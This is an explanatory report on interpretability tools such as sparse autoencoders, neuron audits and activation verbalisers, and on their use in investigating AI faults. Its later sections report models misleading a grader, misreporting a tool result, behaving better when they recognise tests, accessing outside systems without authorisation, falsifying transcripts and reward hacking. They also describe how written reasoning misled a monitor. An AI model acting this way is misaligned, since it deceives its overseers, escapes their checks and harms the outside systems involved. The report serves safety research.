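The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false hit, here 5 per cent, by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to about 0.0000004 and excludes most of the real latents too. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and is designed to keep the share of hits that are false to about 5 per cent or less. Repeating the test on held-out data does better than either, but it uses twice as many answers. If the investigator pooled both samples instead, Bonferroni would find about 31 of the 40 real latents. The advantage of holding data back is that the second sample can come from another subject or dataset.

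The number of tests should include every layer, autoencoder and setting the investigator tried, even those left out of the final write-up. No correction for the number of tests will rule out a latent that differs for an uninteresting reason. For example, the question-mark latent that misled Smith and colleagues did separate harmful from harmless requests in their data, so it would have passed every procedure in the table.

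### Inserting a few words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for latents of that kind. Other researchers had looked for "reasoning" latents by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions contain characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", and a latent for one of these words would separate the two kinds of text as well as a latent for reasoning would.

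In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. They found the words and short phrases on which each latent was most active, inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, and measured how much the latent's activity rose. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the latents responded, counting small effects and using the strongest result from several ways of inserting words. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 per cent of the latents showed large effects.

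The researchers then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded. They used Gemini 3 Pro to form a hypothesis about what each one detected and test it in up to ten rounds. The model wrote text without reasoning that should activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning in ways meant to preserve the meaning but stop the latent activating. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

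Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a vector of length 1 in a single direction, and the rest of the reasoning contributes a vector of the same length spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. In their simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.3, from every strength and sets any strength below that amount to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but nearly all of the reasoning is removed.

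The standard is strict because a capable model with ten attempts might find exceptions to almost any latent. Running the same attacks on latents with well-established meanings would show how many valid latents the test rejects. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss.

### The same test for hallucination and bias

An investigator could apply the test to a "hallucination" latent by inserting the words that most strongly activate it into true answers. Chen and colleagues reported a latent that was active when a model wrongly gave the year 1993. An investigator could put 1993 into sentences where it is the right year. If the latent is just as active there, it detects the year rather than the error. The investigator could also reword a false answer without changing the false claim, for example by writing "the year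 after 1992", and see whether the latent stays active.

Latents for unknown names need a different version of this check, because the name is supposed to activate them. The investigator should vary whatever else unknown names have in common, such as unusual spelling. A real "unknown name" latent should stay inactive on the name of a famous person with a rare surname.

The "Black latent" that Ahsan and Wallace found in clinical notes was also active on mentions of cocaine. A test could add mentions of cocaine to White patients' notes and remove them all from Black patients' notes, without changing the race stated in either. If the latent responded to cocaine mentions rather than race, its label would be wrong, but the model might still be biased, with drug use as a proxy for race.

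In all these tests, the model reads text that someone else wrote. An investigator who wants to explain the model's own answers should also check the latent while the model generates them.

### Latents that depend on the training run

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and compared the results. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. For a smaller autoencoder trained on Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared. Even across nine runs of the smaller autoencoder, about 35 per cent of latents appeared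 in only one run.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. An investigator who trained another autoencoder might never find a latent like this, even if a diagnosis depended on it. Published autoencoders that agree can also be less independent than they look. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope.

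In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small, early language model. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, which may partly reflect the use of smaller autoencoders, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller ones.

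Removing the unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents' labels more often described fragments of words. Together, however, these latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently. An investigator could therefore train several autoencoders, rely on the latents that recur, and treat the unstable ones as a group. But unstable latents are active less often, so their small average effect does not rule out a large role in a rare failure.

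### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents also changes what an autoencoder finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some latents added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. Others represented information it already had, but more specifically, as when one latent splits into several.

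Larger autoencoders also merge concepts. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, and a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one and the sparsity penalty falls. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents and found many such mixtures. A latent for Einstein broke down into several parts, including scientists, Germany and famous people.

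A small autoencoder might have separate latents for women and for nurses, while a large one has a latent for female nurses. Someone investigating bias could then ablate the "women" latent in the large one without changing the stereotype that nurses are women. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size is correct in general and recommend trying several.

The same penalty causes absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a latent in a Gemma model that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. Representing "short" with both latents takes a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength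 of √2, about 1.4, and reconstructs the activation equally well. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and switching the general latent off for that word.

The researchers confirmed this by ablation. Removing the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. But when they first took out the part of the latent's direction that represented "starts with S", removing the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and warned against relying on a single latent to track bias or deception.

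### Testing and revising labels

There are no known correct labels to compare against. Kim and colleagues point out that a bad label may come from the autoencoder, the model that wrote the label or the score used to approve it. A direct check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the latent becomes active.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but text written to fit that description did not activate it. The latent responded to the programming language Dart instead. The other latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

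Researchers have automated this process. *SAGE* (2025) starts with several rival explanations for a latent, writes test texts for each, and accepts, revises or rejects them based on the latent's measured activity. If it accepts two unrelated explanations, the latent probably has two meanings. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that a revised label beat the original for roughly 80 per cent of latents when the stronger models wrote the revisions. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance.

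An accurate description of when a latent is active does not show what the latent does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights to work out which words a latent should promote. They then ablate the latent and compare the effect with that of ablating another latent of matched size, active at the same place. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, the chosen latent had more effect on its predicted word. However, only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models were clearly linked to a coherent set of words, so the method does not assign a meaning to most latents.

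Hypotheses about a model's behaviour need testing as much as labels do. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used latents to suggest how AI agents had changed during training, then checked whether each suggestion helped to tell early transcripts from late ones. Only 9 of 20 suggestions from single latents passed this check, compared with 26 of 29 from groups of related latents. Karvonen and colleagues also test whether the cause found by an interpretability tool could have been guessed without it. They give a language model only a description of the odd behaviour and count how often its first few guesses include that cause. If they usually do, the tool may have contributed little.

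### Reading neurons directly

Many of these problems come from the autoencoder, so a researcher could try working without one. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued for this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He believes that most neurons in modern models already have understandable functions and that the field misread the early evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that Carter and colleagues mapped in their activation atlas. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when a neuron's positive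 and negative activity are counted separately. Around 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

He thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated functions because they develop in small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the mixture was arbitrary.

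Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He says the 90 per cent figure depends on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as one job, and he promises more detail in a companion paper. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. His interest does not show that researchers agree about the work.

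Sceptics can reply with three earlier results. Bricken and colleagues could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in their one-layer model, and Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT for a similar reason. When Veloso and Schütze ablated neurons behind stereotypes in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's factual predictions also got worse. Cammarata could answer the first two by noting that the models were small and the tools weaker. The third is harder to answer, because a neuron can have an understandable function and still be needed for both stereotyped and factual predictions.

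If he is right, investigators would not have to worry about autoencoder seeds, dictionary sizes or reconstruction errors, because the neurons are part of the model. They would still have to test labels, correct for the number of neurons they examined and check for misleading cues. The 90 per cent figure also needs to be compared with the figure for a random network, where labels for latents scored well too.

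### Controls to report

A claim that particular features explain a failure should come with:

- the result of the same analysis on a network with random weights
- the number of latents, layers and settings tried, and the correction used
- the score on held-out data, preferably from another subject
- the latent's response when its favourite words appear without the fault, and when the fault appears without those words
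- whether the finding survives a new seed and a different number of latents
- tests of the label on newly written text
- the results for a plain probe, and for random latents changed by the same amount
- what someone could have guessed from the model's behaviour alone

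## Investigations of deployed and pre-release models

Investigators of a real failure sometimes have only one transcript to work from. Anthropic has read its models' internal activations in pre-release audits and in an inquiry into a series of security incidents. OpenAI traced a strange verbal habit in its models to a training reward, and mentioned no internal evidence in its account of the search. In these cases, internal readings were mostly a source of hypotheses, and the stronger evidence about causes came from training data, edited transcripts and word counts.

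### Faults found before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used NLAs, which turn activations into written descriptions, to examine several odd behaviours. In the clearest case Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The model replied in Russian to one English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" was not the trigger.

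The researchers then compared five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions named the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" first language. This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. The researchers later found such examples in the fine-tuning data.

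Few investigations of real faults trace an internal reading to particular training examples, as this one did. Retraining the model without those examples would show whether they were the whole cause. It is also unclear how much the NLA helped, since a developer whose model replied in Russian might have searched the fine-tuning data for Russian responses anyway.

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. It might have been planning to deceive the user, or it might have worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result.

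The NLA's descriptions supported the second explanation. They indicated that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder latents. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the first did so more strongly. The latents confirmed the NLA's explanation, and the graph also estimated causal influence, which the descriptions could not do.

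Opus 4.6 also had a fault that the researchers called answer thrashing. It would repeatedly give a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its working kept producing 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers, and they report that the NLA helped them trace the behaviour to its training data.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a more worrying example. During training, a task instructed the model not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, though nothing in the model's written output did. Anthropic said in its announcement that the NLA revealed the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. That may be right, but the false statement is suspicious enough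 that a language model describing the activation could have inferred the motive from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar reading in a simpler setting. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. As with the rabbit couplet, the researchers steered the model by editing the NLA's description of one token, changing "reward" to "penalty". The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

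The edit did not include the number the model should give, so it could not have worked just by making a particular word more likely. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can also fail because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising evaluations and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness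 from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this awareness with an NLA. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the description of each token. If any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. The grader agreed with human judgements on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

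The method flags a transcript if it flags even one token, so false alarms are likely. If it wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, it would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The researchers therefore ran it on 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using the model for coding. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten evaluations the model never said it suspected a test.

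Nobody can directly observe evaluation awareness in a model, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

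The measure did badly on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model said it suspected a test more often than the NLA indicated, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20 per cent does not mean the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a test.

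### Did Claude think the internet was simulated?

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, repeatedly wrote that their environment was simulated.

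Anthropic's first report, in July, largely accepted those statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The diagnosis depends on what Claude believed, because a model that suspects it is on the real internet and carries on has a more dangerous fault than the poor judgement of one that honestly mistakes the internet for a simulation.

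The investigators used an NLA and a second tool, called the template lens, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed. A word's template is the average of the activations that occur just before that word in a large body of text. The lens measures how closely a new activation resembles this average. If an activation resembles the template for "perhaps", the model is in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it goes on to write something else. A template needs no machine-written label, because the word itself is the label. However, the lens gives only a score for a single word, which does not show what the model is uncertain about.

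| Signal | Where the investigators looked | How often they found it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt, such as "probably" (template lens) | Tokens in sentences that called the surroundings simulated | 11.6% | 8.2% in a matched control |
| "This is real" (NLA) | Actions where the reasoning called the surroundings simulated | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
| Rationalisation (NLA) | Answers that called the model's actions harmless and its surroundings simulated | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |

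The sentences in the first row contained no words of doubt, but most of the signal also appeared in the control, which leaves only 3.4 percentage points to explain. That remainder could reflect uncertainty about something else, such as whether the model's next step would work.

For the second row, the investigators excluded cases where the nearby text already used the word "real" or questioned the simulation. The result lacks a comparison with how often the NLA produces the same reading when a model really is in a simulation. NLAs often get details wrong, and "real" can also mean that something works as expected, so without that comparison the 19 per cent could reflect either hidden doubt or the tool's ordinary error rate.

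The third signal came from pausing the transcript and asking the model whether its actions could affect real people or systems. Anthropic ran the NLA five times on each answer and required at least ten tokens with signs of rationalisation in at least three of the runs. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this description may be benign and only summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task.

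For the research model, the investigators included a comparison. In 210 answers, the model said it would not act against a real target but continued with its task anyway, and 10 of these answers showed stable signs of rationalisation. Answers in which it accepted that the targets were real and stopped showed no reliable sign. But this result also fits the benign reading, because an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing.

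Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own but "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives the results some weight because they are consistent with the model's answers to other questions. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the investigators described its answer as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

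Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than evidence from its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet written reasoning had misled the company in July, and it also misled one of its automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

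### Editing the transcripts

The investigators learned more by editing the models' transcripts. In a resampling experiment, they cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited it, ran the model from there many times and counted how often it took the harmful action. This is an intervention like steering or ablation, except that it changes the text instead of a feature.

They first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of the real internet by showing separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but something in the context was biasing it.

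| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | Said the target might be real: up from 11% to 88%. Took the action: about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | Took the action by the original route: 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the action | Stopped: 90%, compared with 0% without a reminder |
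| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped: 40% |
| Research model | A real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stopped: down from 5.5% to 0% |
| Research model | Reasoning that began by stating the system was real | Stopped: 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | More evidence that the company was real | Acted on the target: 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted on the target: 23% |

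The results point to different causes in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. More evidence that the target was real made no difference, while a notice about permission removed most of the behaviour. Mythos 5 changed its actions only when it was certain that it was not in a simulation, and not when it merely had doubts. The reminder lost much of its effect after three turns, which suggests that the model's own recent activity led it to continue. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

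The research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped of its own accord. When the investigators replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who saw only the original transcript would have had a much better impression of the model.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Each replay began partway through, so the model could see its own earlier misconduct and may have been continuing a pattern. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the responses to the tested model's actions, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. Even so, resampling showed which changes altered the behaviour, while the activation readings only suggested what the model might have been representing. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' earlier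 finding that such readings did not help an agent predict the effects of prompt edits.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning. It used language models, not features, to search records of reinforcement learning for cases in which a model recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. Mild cases appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded them.

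A much rarer but closer match appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It was right about this in training, which may have biased it towards the same conclusion elsewhere. Anthropic did not establish that these episodes caused the incident.

The best evidence came from training two versions of the model from the same midpoint. One received more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the midpoint version averaged 5.2, the version with the extra tasks 2.8, and Mythos 5 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers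 that a mistake.

This comparison shows which training would have reduced the fault, but not what caused it. Anthropic concludes it could not identify a single root cause.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI did find a convincing cause for a much less serious fault. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit to its cause. Goodfire's researchers later planted the same habit in a model as a test.

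The investigation began with complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of verbal habits. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a larger one.

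The company then looked at which users were seeing goblins. "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it. If the goblins had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

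OpenAI then examined training by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher, doing so in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This is a kind of matched-pair design, although the answers may also have differed in other ways.

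The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, so it alone did not explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the behaviour had transferred from the Nerdy condition to the other. Later training could then reinforce it, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

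OpenAI built this explanation from usage counts, comparisons of training outputs, an audit of rewards and a search of the data. It mentions no latents, probes or other internal evidence. The case is strong because several kinds of evidence agree, but it lacks a final test, which a later model trained without the reward would provide. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

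Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. An investigator cannot search for a mistaken belief about a simulation in the same way, because the same words can express either an honest mistake or an excuse.

### An investigation without internal evidence

In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post, examines the reports on this incident. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's own report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either.

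The transcripts in this case were of doubtful reliability because the agents had tried to tamper with them. According to Henry, METR found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. METR also had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either. Without access, researchers could not run new resampling experiments or read the model's activations.

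Henry argues that the model seemed unreadable only because nobody had read it. That claim is hard to assess, since existing tools might have revealed little. In Anthropic's inquiry, investigators had access to the models but obtained only weak evidence from their activations. Still, an investigator who cannot run a model cannot check its account of itself against its internals. Developers can avoid that problem by keeping models involved in serious incidents available for study.

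### How laboratories now rank this work

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had scaled back their research on sparse autoencoders, wrote that they had moved more broadly from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to solving specific problems in AI safety with whatever method works. They now judge progress by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. For example, they can judge a method for suppressing evaluation awareness by how much it changes a model's behaviour on tests.

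They criticise their own earlier work on autoencoders because, for much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. They could improve that score without learning whether the latents were useful for anything. They learned far more from practical tests, such as comparing latents with plain probes. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovery.

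Nanda and colleagues' main example of the new approach is the Sonnet 4.5 audit. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the audit to argue that simple steering can be more effective than complex methods. One reader objected in a comment on the DeepMind post that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that demanding a clear route to impact could prevent them. Nanda and colleagues accept that the more ambitious programme might succeed with more time and investment, and they do not ask others to stop pursuing it.

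Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

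Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on diagnosis. First, real incidents have created a need for forensic investigation, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Second, written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning was the source that Anthropic's investigators trusted most in September. The risk that it will become less reliable makes better internal tools more valuable, even though the present ones gave weak results.

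Both laboratories still study the insides of models, but they have moved away from a complete map as the main goal and towards tools they can test on a particular problem.

### Monitoring models in use

After release, a company could use a feature map to monitor latents linked to known faults, as OpenAI's researchers proposed for the toxic persona latent. The monitoring that companies describe mostly uses simpler tools, such as probes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The company built probes to detect this signal while a model is working. The title's claim that models "know" goes further than this evidence.

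Anthropic's product safeguards also seem to include probes. When the company tested whether its security classifiers would have caught the three main incidents, it used what it calls probe scores for the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag would have been enough to end the session. This protection is useful, but the classifiers detect dangerous security work in general, so they would flag a model following a malicious user's instructions as readily as one that had misjudged its surroundings.

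Interest extends beyond AI companies. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a Risk.net podcast, features two quantitative analysts at Barclays who have a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Banks have good reason to want explanations for a model's decisions, but their interest does not show that a feature map can provide them. To show that, a company would need to publish how often its monitor caught real faults, how often it raised false alarms, and whether the latents it flagged led investigators to the right cause.
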